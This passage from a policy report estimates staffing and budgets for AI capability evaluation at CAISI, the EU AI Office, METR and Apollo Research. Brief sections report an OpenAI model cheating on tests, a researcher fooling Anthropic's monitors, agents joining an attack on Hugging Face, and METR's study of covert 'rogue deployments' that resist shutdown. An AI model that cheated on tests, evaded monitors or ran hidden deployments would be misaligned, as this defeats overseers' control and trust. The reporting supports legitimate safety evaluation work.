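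The administration's 2027 request would therefore pay for about 60 people, close to IFP's minimum. IFP notes that the request predates the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which IFP considers a significant jump in AI models' ability to carry out large cyber-attacks without human help.

### Where elicitation appears in the estimate

IFP has no separate budget line for elicitation and puts most of it under the $13.7 million workstream for monitoring and running evaluations. It expects testers in that workstream to experiment with scaffolds and read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether the model found an answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

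The same 39 people would analyse foreign AI adoption, work with the intelligence agencies and help set up a centre for sharing information about AI-enabled attacks. If half of them ran tests and spent between a fifth and a half of their time on elicitation, the equipped centre would have 4–10 full-time equivalents on that work. At $454,000 each, they would account for roughly $2–5 million of the $84 million. Some of the 70 people who build evaluations would also do elicitation, since they have to try different setups to find out whether a new test works.

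The wider category is easier to estimate. The two workstreams that build and run evaluations account for $38.3 million and about 109 people, excluding support staff. These figures are an upper limit for the middle count because both workstreams also cover other work, such as writing standards for secure data centres.

The computing budget in this plan looks small. It is 8 per cent of the base, or about $5.7 million in the $84 million version. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on its most expensive run of GPT-6 Astra through one set of puzzle games, and at that price $5.7 million would buy a little over 200 runs. A centre that tested ten models a year could afford about 20 such runs on each, spread over cyber, biology, chemistry and other areas. Many tests cost far less, and companies may provide free access. But the British institute's warning about low-budget cyber tests suggests that an 8 per cent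 allowance could leave some models under-elicited.

IFP also expects the cost of building tests to fall after the first few years. It argues that evaluations can last for many years without major updates, so engineers could move on to running them. That seems optimistic for tests of general ability, such as ARC-AGI-3, which can no longer measure improvement once the best model gets nearly full marks. Tests for specific weaknesses, such as a known type of backdoor, might last longer.

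### How many people the centre employs

Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times the centre's staff. The British institute has just over 100 technical staff, so if Transformer was comparing technical staff, the centre has about 33 or somewhat fewer. If it was comparing all staff, and the British institute employs 125 to 150 people, the centre has at most 42 to 50.

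The centre's budget implies a similar number. At IFP's full cost of $454,000 per person, $15 million would support 33 people and $10 million would support 22. Real costs could be lower because not everyone is at the top of the pay scale. About 30 is a reasonable estimate for the wide count, within a range of 20 to 45. The Associated Press reports an unspecified number of departures, so the lower half of the range is more likely for late 2026.

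If two-thirds of those 30 people build or run capability tests and spend a fifth of their time on elicitation, the centre has the equivalent of about four full-time staff working on it. If they spend half their time on it, the equivalent is ten. Two resignations from such a small team could remove much of the government's practical knowledge of how to get good results from a particular company's models. Transformer credits the centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led alignment research on language models at OpenAI.

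Other agencies employ some contributors to the centre's work. IFP expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help develop tests that need expertise in chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also suggests that agencies could lend staff to the centre or buy evaluations from it. Those arrangements would increase the centre's capacity without changing its appropriation, much as British defence scientists add to the work of the institute in London.

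IFP argues that the administration could raise the centre's budget without a new law by moving money within NIST, and describes about 70 per cent of the agency's main research account as flexible. Raising the budget from $15 million to $84 million would take $69 million, or 8 per cent of the $843.9 million for laboratory programmes in 2026. But Federal Budget IQ notes that the 2026 spending law restricts agencies' ability to reallocate resources, and that they need the committees' approval to cut any programme listed in the accompanying report. NIST's leaders probably have less freedom to move money than IFP's percentage suggests.

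### Would matching Britain cost $850 million?

IFP claims that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. The British institute's annual budget is $88 million, so this estimate is correct only if the American government spends 9.7 times as much overall as the British government.

That ratio looks too high. Very roughly, the American federal government spends $7 trillion a year and the British public sector spends $1.8 trillion, a ratio of about four. The table shows the result at both ratios for several possible British budgets: the reported £66 million, the low and high estimates from the 2025 Spending Review, and the £106 million estimate that includes the October 2026 money.

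| British institute's annual budget | In dollars | American equivalent, ratio of 4 | American equivalent, ratio of 9.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million | $80 million | $320 million | $770 million |
| £66 million | $88 million | $350 million | $850 million |
| £80 million | $107 million | $430 million | $1,030 million |
| £106 million | $141 million | $570 million | $1,370 million |

At a ratio of four, IFP's figure would be right only if the British institute had an annual budget of about £160 million. IFP may have defined British government spending more narrowly, for example by leaving out pensions, benefits and debt interest, but it would then have to leave them out of the American total too. A better estimate of the equivalent American budget is about $350 million, which is still 35 times the centre's appropriation.

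A share of government spending is a poor guide to what the centre needs, because testing a model for hacking skill costs about the same in Washington as in London, whatever the size of the government paying for it. IFP's estimate of $84 million, built up from tasks and salaries, is more useful for planning and is almost the same as the British institute's actual budget.

### The order to stop publishing

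In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. The centre had published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a month earlier. Transformer reports, citing two people familiar with the centre's role, that staff there continued to test models and do research after the order.

A few days before the reports of the order emerged, President Trump gave other agencies a large part in testing. An executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Those agencies also decide how capable a model must be to fall under the process, and the NSA's director decides when to share results with AI developers and researchers. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina,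 describes this arrangement in a letter to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to break into a network could help an attacker do the same. Budd accepted that national security concerns were legitimate, praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the agency and the centre to work together. But he asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, because its findings help outside researchers and show businesses the weaknesses of Chinese models.

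Outsiders also cannot judge how well the centre elicits a model's abilities, because it keeps secret the tools, number of attempts and computing budget its testers used. Transformer notes that documents accompanying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the centre. This is weak evidence that the centre found less, since it may have reported its findings privately.

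The executive order also makes American spending on evaluation harder to count. The centre's budget excludes any staff and computing that the NSA and the other agencies devote to the classified process. The federal government may therefore employ many more people on capability evaluation than the centre's 30 or so, with no public record of how many work on elicitation.

### Changes of leadership and control

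The centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, attributes his removal to his previous job at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, left after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, then became acting director. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent head.

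Burns's removal could make recruitment harder. Many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. A candidate who might lose a government job because of a former employer has a reason besides higher pay to stay in the private sector.

In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says Lutnick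 had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Three people would be about a tenth of the centre's estimated staff. If they moved to the White House payroll, the centre could appear to shrink even though they kept doing the same work. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, described a looser arrangement in which the administration had asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office.

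Critics told the Associated Press that White House control could lead the administration to soften or suppress findings that the AI industry disliked. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The British institute also moved closer to the head of government in 2026, but it kept publishing research and was promised £120 million in new funding. By mid-November, the American centre had received neither permission to resume publishing nor a larger appropriation.

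A voluntary agreement that Trump signed with six technology companies in September may also reduce the centre's role. The companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor their models' safety, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), and an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what government testing was for if companies were setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. The auditors will need people with the same skills as the centre's testers, and the companies can pay them more.

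## The EU AI Office and other national institutes

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The British and American institutes depend on companies' cooperation, but the AI Office has legal powers. According to the Commission, it can evaluate models, demand information and changes from developers, and impose sanctions. From August 2026, developers must give the office any model access it needs. Testers must still elicit a model's best performance, and the office relies on a small technical staff and outside contractors to do this.

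### The AI safety unit

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* that the AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The figures come from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, had asked her whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She replied that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

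The figure of 40 is the right one to compare with other testing bodies, because the rest of the office includes lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and one of its six units promotes AI and robotics research.

Even the safety unit doesn't spend all its time testing models, because it also has to read companies' safety documents and deal with their staff. If 20 to 30 of its members are technical and spend half their time on capability evaluation, the middle count is 10 to 15 full-time equivalents. If a fifth of that evaluation time goes to elicitation, the narrow count is two or three. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adds some capacity from outside the office. It supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos.

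Recruitment has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, reports that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. The British institute pays up to £145,000 (about $193,000), or 60 per cent more than the top of that range, although EU staff pay little tax. Commission staff must be EU citizens, while the British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other work while they wait. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the British institute in 2025.

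The British institute said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, and Transformer reports the same figures. For a broad count of its staff, 250 is therefore a better figure than the 125 to 150 that its technical staff alone would suggest. It was about twice the size of the AI Office, which had just over 125 staff at the time.

The office's budget is harder to compare. Transformer cites a figure of €46.5 million from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and compares it with the £100 million the British government used to start its taskforce. Neither sum is an annual budget, so their ratio is a poor guide to what the two bodies can spend in a year.

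### The €9 million tender

In 2025 the AI Office invited outside organisations to bid for contracts to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models. The contracts totalled €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on the procurement website licitatia.ro, estimates €9,330,000 for the July notice. Both figures predate the bids, so the Commission may have agreed to pay less. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*.

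The Commission divided the work into six lots. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists their values, including €2 million for cyber offence. The table combines these values with the contractors named in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) and The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026).

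| Lot | Value | Contractors named |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | – |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | METR and Epoch AI, probably with Equistamp |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | Lots 4–6 share €3.48 million | FAR.AI (subcontractor) |
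| 5. Sociotechnical risks | See lot 4 | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6. Software for testing AI agents | See lot 4 | – |

The Irish Times doesn't give lot numbers, but METR and Epoch AI's work on loss of control (AI systems escaping human oversight) matches lot 3. The contract provides a small part of METR's income.

The contracts for lots 1 and 5 run for about three years. If the others do too, the whole tender is worth roughly €3 million a year. Lot 1 comes to €600,000 a year for six organisations, an average of €100,000 each, which might pay for half a researcher once overheads are included. Someone reading a list of a dozen respected organisations can therefore overestimate how many people are doing the work.

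### What the contractors do

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, sets out much the same sequence for each of the first five lots. Contractors and AI Office staff hold workshops on how a model could contribute to serious harm. They turn the results into scenarios and thresholds, such as a level of skill above which a model would be dangerous. The contractors then bring in existing public tests and build new ones that only the Commission can see, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. They also write a standard procedure for using the tests and reporting the results.

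On request, the contractors carry out more complex work, including red-teaming and uplift studies. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system's help. The contractors also regularly brief the office on new models, incidents, safeguards and elicitation techniques.

In its summary of the tasks, the Commission mentions elicitation by name only for those briefings, but the other work also depends on it. Suppose the contractors set a threshold of 60 per cent on a virology test, and a model scores 50 per cent with a plain prompt but 65 per cent with a search tool and several attempts. If the standard procedure did not specify the setup, two testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

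In biology, the surrounding work takes a lot of labour. SecureBio (2026) will adapt existing tests, including its own Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones where coverage is thin. It will also measure how human experts perform, so that the office can interpret a model's score. All of this work belongs in the middle count rather than the narrow one.

Lot 6 is probably the closest to elicitation research. It pays for software, cloud computing support and a method for testing models as agents, which take actions over many steps. The software must set how much history a model can see and which tools it can use. Similar choices changed OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3. But the Commission wants a working system for its own tests, and none of the six lots is mainly for developing better elicitation methods.

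€3 million a year would support 15 people at €200,000 each, or eight at the $454,000 each that IFP estimated for the American centre. If they spend half their time on capability evaluation and a fifth of that on elicitation, the contracts add four to eight full-time equivalents in capability evaluation (the middle count) and one or two in elicitation (the narrow count). Together with the safety unit, the AI Office would have about 14 to 23 people on capability evaluation and three to five on elicitation. These estimates depend more on the assumed division of time than on the exact value of the tender.

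### Contractors with several clients

The same specialists often work for more than one government or company. SecureBio's European contract is its second large government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the American centre. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists technical consultations for the AI Office in 2026 alongside work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Counting these organisations' full staff once for each client would greatly overstate the number of evaluators.

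By sharing contractors, a small public body can buy a few months of a virologist's time without hiring one, and can use teams that already know some of a model's quirks from testing it for another client. But the office then depends on organisations that do business with the companies it regulates, and it loses their practical knowledge when a contract ends unless they train its own staff.

Philanthropy may also subsidise some of the work. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, argues that the AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce safety standards on manipulation and that non-profits have stepped in to help. It recommends $500,000 for a team at FAR.AI, which is a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Founders Pledge is appealing to donors, so it has a reason to emphasise the office's lack of capacity. If donors cover part of what the team does for the office, that work costs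 more than the value of the public contract suggests.

### From announcement to staff at work

The AI Office took about two years to reach the size the Commission had announced. In early 2024 the Commission told member governments that the office would need about 100 staff, 20 of them transferred from elsewhere in the Commission, and that it did not expect extra money from the EU's 2021–27 budget (Euronews, 2024). By May 2024 the planned total was 140 (Eunews, 2024). The office had just over 125 staff in autumn 2025 and hoped to add 35 by the end of that year, but Virkkunen gave the figure in 2026 as only "more than 140".

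Senior technical posts took even longer to fill. Applications for a lead scientific adviser, who would help evaluate general-purpose models, closed in December 2024. That job and the post of head of the safety unit were both still vacant in autumn 2025. The University of Oxford has since announced that Alessandro Abate, a professor who works on verifying and controlling complex systems, has become the adviser. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) was again recruiting technology specialists for the teams that supervise AI companies.

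The EU AI Office's safety unit grew from one employee to more than 40 during this period. A count of institutes would have missed this growth because it would have recorded one European office throughout. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thought even that kind of growth inadequate and called for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem, because governments use the word "institute" for very different arrangements:

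- Canada's 2024 federal budget provided C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, an average of C$10 million a year. The institute funds outside researchers as well as work inside government.
- Australia's government allotted A$29.9 million to an institute that it announced in November 2025.
- Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology in general, so that sum is not a budget for testing AI.
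- Japan placed its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an existing public body. It has published guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming.
- South Korea opened its institute in 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory.
- France's institute, INESIA, coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria. It is not a separate legal entity.
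- India chose a "hub and spoke" model, in which a central office works with universities and other partners.
- China's AI Safety and Development Association brings together existing universities and research organisations.

Only the Canadian and Australian sums are specifically for a new institute, and neither shows how much is spent on testing. Under the French, Indian and Chinese arrangements, a researcher may keep the same employer and salary after joining the institute. Counting that researcher as new staff would overstate growth, because the government would only have reorganised existing work.

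### Joint testing exercises

Several of these bodies also test models together. Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B. Later exercises covered performance in different languages and the behaviour of AI agents, including their cyber skills.

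The exercise on agents is relevant to elicitation because its main purpose was to improve testing methods rather than rank models. When two institutes run the same model on the same tasks and get different scores, they can compare their setups to find the cause.

Such exercises need few people. If ten institutes each assigned three staff for two months, the total would be five full-time equivalents for the year. All ten could truthfully say they took part in testing advanced AI, even if none had a permanent elicitation team.

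## METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies how much advanced AI systems can do without human help and whether their developers could lose control of them. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It grew out of evaluation work at another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and took its current name in December 2023 as it became independent. METR has no legal powers, so it can test unreleased models only if their developers agree.

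### Donations and one small contract

Donors provide nearly all of METR's income. The first large grant came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED through which foundations and wealthy individuals jointly fund ambitious projects. In 2024 the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million. METR planned to develop tests of whether models can act as autonomous agents and to help companies and governments run those tests, so nearly all of this money is for capability evaluation.

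The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) gives 2027 as the date by which any new AI system should be able to undergo rigorous safety evaluation before release. METR's share of the grant comes to about $5.7 million a year if spread evenly over 2025 through 2027.

METR also thanks individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which combine money from many donors. It doesn't say how much each gave. One of the few grants of known size came in 2025 from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records it as $548,000, but $428,000 of that was a matching pledge, which normally pays out only if other donors give too.

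Some of METR's money comes from governments. The British AI Security Institute is one of its donors, so adding METR's budget to the institute's would count the donation twice. METR also has a share of the EU AI Office's contract on loss of control, which probably pays its contractors about €600,000 a year in total.

METR's public list of donors may be incomplete. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information about its funding and its relationships with AI companies into six levels of confidentiality, and only the lowest is public.

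### Revenue, spending and new commitments

METR took in $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million in the fiscal year ending in December 2024, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Contributions made up 99.7 per cent of its revenue, and METR reported no income from services. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile on a website for grant-makers, gives the same totals but wrongly dates them to 2025.

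Impala also lists 2024 grants to METR from the Alignment Research Center, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The largest was just over $4.5 million and the second largest was $184,000. If the largest came from the Alignment Research Center, METR's former parent, about a third of METR's revenue that year was money transferred during the split rather than new support for evaluation.

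The 2024 spending figure probably slightly understates the cost of the year's work. Six of METR's senior or best-paid staff also received a combined $458,000 from a related organisation, probably the Alignment Research Center before METR took over their pay. METR's own payroll was $4.1 million, half its spending. Its net assets at the end of the year exactly equalled its surplus for the year, so the new charity started with no net assets.

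METR has raised far more since then. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that its three main areas of work (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) could each use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. That is more than eight times what it spent in 2024, but donors may pay it over several years. It would provide about $24 million a year over three years, or about $14 million a year over five.

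### Free models but no fees

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and takes no payment for evaluating their models or reviewing their risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. By contrast, Apollo Research generally asks for fair market payment, according to the policy in its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*.

METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, according to METR's *Why donate?*. It used to accept such donations, but not from senior decision-makers, and it kept the total below half of its funding. The stricter rule makes sense because an employee with shares could gain or lose money from METR's findings. As worded, though, it doesn't cover former employees, who may still hold shares.

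OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI have all given METR free access to their models and free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for model use. METR calls the free tokens "significant" and uses them for general research and engineering as well as evaluations. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an online post about its earlier work, also mentions computing credits. METR doesn't publish the amount or value of this support, so outsiders can't estimate how much it adds to the budget.

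Free tokens are probably less of a threat to METR's independence than cash. METR can't use them to pay salaries, and a company that supplies more of them allows more thorough tests of its own models. Losing them would raise METR's costs, but with $71 million in new commitments, it could probably afford to buy what it needs to test released models.

Access to unreleased models and internal records is harder to replace, because METR cannot buy it elsewhere. An evaluator who will need a company's cooperation again has a reason to go easy on it, even if the company never asks for leniency. METR listed 22 evaluations and assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, and 19 of them were partnerships with companies. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

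METR has acknowledged that free access gives it conflicting incentives. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain in the relevant report. It also discloses some of what companies redact. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses four AI companies, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes. Outsiders have less information for judging a November 2026 study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls "heavily redacted".

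METR has still published findings that its partners would not have welcomed. One of its researchers disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring systems with modest effort, and METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests. These publications are fairly good evidence that the companies don't control METR's conclusions, although outsiders can't see what METR left out.

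### Time horizons

METR is best known for a graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It measures length by timing people on a large set of tasks, many of them in software engineering, and runs each model on the same set. It then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

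On this curve, the odds of success on a task equal (h/t)^β, where h is the model's horizon, t is the time a person needs, and β measures how quickly performance falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is two hours and β is 1, the model's chance of success is 67 per cent on a one-hour task, 50 per cent on a two-hour task and 11 per cent on a 16-hour task.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months over six years. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months, probably because progress has sped up.

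Weak elicitation would make a model seem less capable than it is. If horizons double every four months, a poor scaffold that halves a model's measured time horizon would make the model appear four months behind its true position.

For the strongest models, a shortage of hard tasks has caused larger errors. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, so METR had little evidence of the limit of the model's ability. The top of the range is 13 times the bottom, equivalent to about 15 months of progress at the four-month rate. METR needed new tasks to fix this, because better prompts could not have.

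METR released an updated graph in November 2026, covering much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Tasks like these take more staff time. Paying someone $100 an hour to complete a 200-hour task, just to time them, would cost $20,000. For the longest tasks, METR used estimates of how long people would need. Open-ended tasks also make elicitation slower. A tester can try 50 prompts overnight if a program checks the answers, but not if a researcher has to judge every result.

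### From testing models to assessing companies

METR now spends more of its effort on companies' safety measures and less on testing individual models. The table counts the evaluations and assessments on METR's list, plus four that it published in October and November 2026.

| Year | Evaluations of particular models | Company reviews, monitoring tests and investigations |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
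| 2024 | 3 | 0 |
| 2025 | 9 | 2 |
| 2026, to mid-November | 2 | 9 |

The table exaggerates the change because it leaves out time-horizon measurements that METR published without a separate report. It also counts a review of one section of a company's document the same as the Frontier Risk Report, for which METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

In that report, METR asked whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The capability tests included four of METR's own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The report also covered whether agents would attempt harmful actions and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

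METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down (*Progress Report*, 2026). The conclusion about large deployments depends on what the agents were unable to do, so it could be too reassuring if the testers failed to bring out their full skill at concealment.

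Some of the newer work needs no elicitation. To test Anthropic's monitoring, METR embedded a researcher in the company for three weeks with access to internal systems. The researcher acted as a misbehaving AI model and looked for ways to disable or fool the monitors. Using a person shows what a skilled attacker could do without relying on a model to perform at its best, but it shows less about what current models could do. METR judged that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. In October, METR published a similar three-week test at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

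### How many staff work on elicitation

METR listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff on 24 November 2026. Two days earlier it had listed 27 and 6, so a count from any one day could be off by two or three. Its leaders include Barnes (chief executive), Chris Painter (president) and a chief operating officer who joined between March and June. Adding these three, up to three other leaders and one to five policy staff gives a total of 36 to 44. About 40 is a reasonable estimate for the wide count, which excludes advisers, outside collaborators and specialist partners.

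Growth in METR's employee count overstates growth in the work done. Some of the people it hired into full-time jobs in the first half of 2026 were already working for it as infrastructure contractors, who would not have been counted as employees.

METR asked donors for about $5 million each for capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring, its three main areas. If its roughly 26 technical staff are also split evenly, about nine work on each. Capability evidence takes up about a third of the Frontier Risk Report, so the risk assessment staff might add another three full-time equivalents to capability evaluation. That brings the middle count to about 12.

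If those 12 spend between a fifth and a half of their time on elicitation, the narrow count is two to six. The figure could be higher because some monitoring research measures how well agents can evade detection, which is also a capability. It could be lower if investigations of AI incidents take staff away from testing. METR and Redwood Research spent part of the summer investigating how hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

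Elicitation has long been only one part of the job at METR. Its 2024 job advertisement, *Machine Learning Research Engineer/Scientist*, lists experiments on how elicitation techniques affect test results alongside writing tasks, running evaluations and improving the research tools. METR has since released Hawk, a platform for running large numbers of tests in the cloud, which it built on the British institute's Inspect software. An engineer who works on Hawk makes it easier to try many elicitation setups, but would probably not be counted as an elicitation researcher.

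### Pay and recruitment

METR has raised its salaries. A METR advertisement from April 2025 offered $158,000 to $276,000. By March 2026, METR's *Member of technical staff research* listed a range of $250,000 to $450,000 for researchers and said METR was willing to pay exceptional candidates much more. The midpoint rose by about 60 per cent, although the two jobs may not be equivalent. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* offers up to $579,000.

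Government testers earn much less. The British institute's ordinary maximum, about $193,000, is below the bottom of METR's range for researchers.

METR claims in *Careers* that its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI companies. It describes its pay in another advertisement, METR (2026), as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco area "excluding equity". That exception matters because AI companies often give employees a large part of their pay in shares. For example, an engineer with a salary of $400,000 and shares worth $600,000 a year would give up 60 per cent of that income by moving to METR at the same salary. The gap is now easier to measure for Anthropic's employees, because the company's recent stock market listing gave their shares a public price.

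Higher pay makes elicitation more expensive too. If METR's 40 or so staff earn an average of $300,000, its payroll is about $12 million a year. In 2024, its total spending was twice its payroll, and at the same ratio it would now spend about $24 million a year. This is probably near the upper end of the plausible range, because METR sought only about $15 million for its main work in 2026. If spending is proportional to technical staff time, METR spends $7–11 million a year on capability evaluation, including $1.4–5.5 million on elicitation.

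Barnes has said that fundraising limits METR's recruitment to some degree, especially because AI companies' pay has risen so fast. By September 2026, money seemed to be less of an obstacle. According to Business Standard, she told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. If suitable people remain scarce, some of the $71 million will go towards higher pay for each researcher, and METR's budget will grow faster than the amount of elicitation it can do.

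## Apollo Research and paid evaluation work

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It began in 2023 and has offices in London and San Francisco. Unlike METR, it charges AI companies for its work, and it became a for-profit company in January 2026. Grants, government contracts, fees from AI companies and investment have funded Apollo's work. Much of that work has little to do with measuring what models can do.

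### From start-up grant to company

Open Philanthropy gave Apollo a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* describes a plan to research how to evaluate whether models are aligned and safe, with a focus on interpretability and detecting deception. Another grant of $2,178,700, for general support, brought Open Philanthropy's total to $3.7 million. Apollo could spend the general support on any of its teams, so the total doesn't show how much it spent on evaluation.

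Apollo Research took on paid work early. It reported after its first year that, by May 2024, the British AI Security Institute had contracted it to develop tests for deception, and it had red-teamed OpenAI's fine-tuning service before the service launched. The institute's budget therefore already includes some of Apollo's income.

At the end of 2024 Apollo had enough money for about nine months, which would make it hard to promise a researcher a three-year project. Its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising and were still looking for donors who would commit to recurring seven-figure sums. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) also says that the organization's salaries were uncompetitive.

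At the time, Apollo still expected to remain a non-profit. Its American foundation had just gained charitable status, and Apollo planned to leave its fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money and administration for a project. It left a year later, but did so by becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) argued that demand for its research and tests was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. It also expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to influence how that market develops.

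METR later raised its $71 million in commitments as a non-profit, which weakens the argument about scale. But Apollo could not have known in January that donors would become so generous, and they might not have been as generous to two organisations at once.

Investors funded the product side of the new company through a seed round (an early sale of shares) led by the venture capital firm 50Y. The other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had wanted to put in more than it was raising, but did not give the amount. Philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research.

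The company also hired a valuation firm to price the non-profit's donor-funded intellectual property, then bought it at that price. Otherwise, investors would have received the results of charitable grants for free. The non-profit will spend its remaining money on its original mission, possibly by supporting other evaluation research, so some of the investors' money may eventually be given out as grants.

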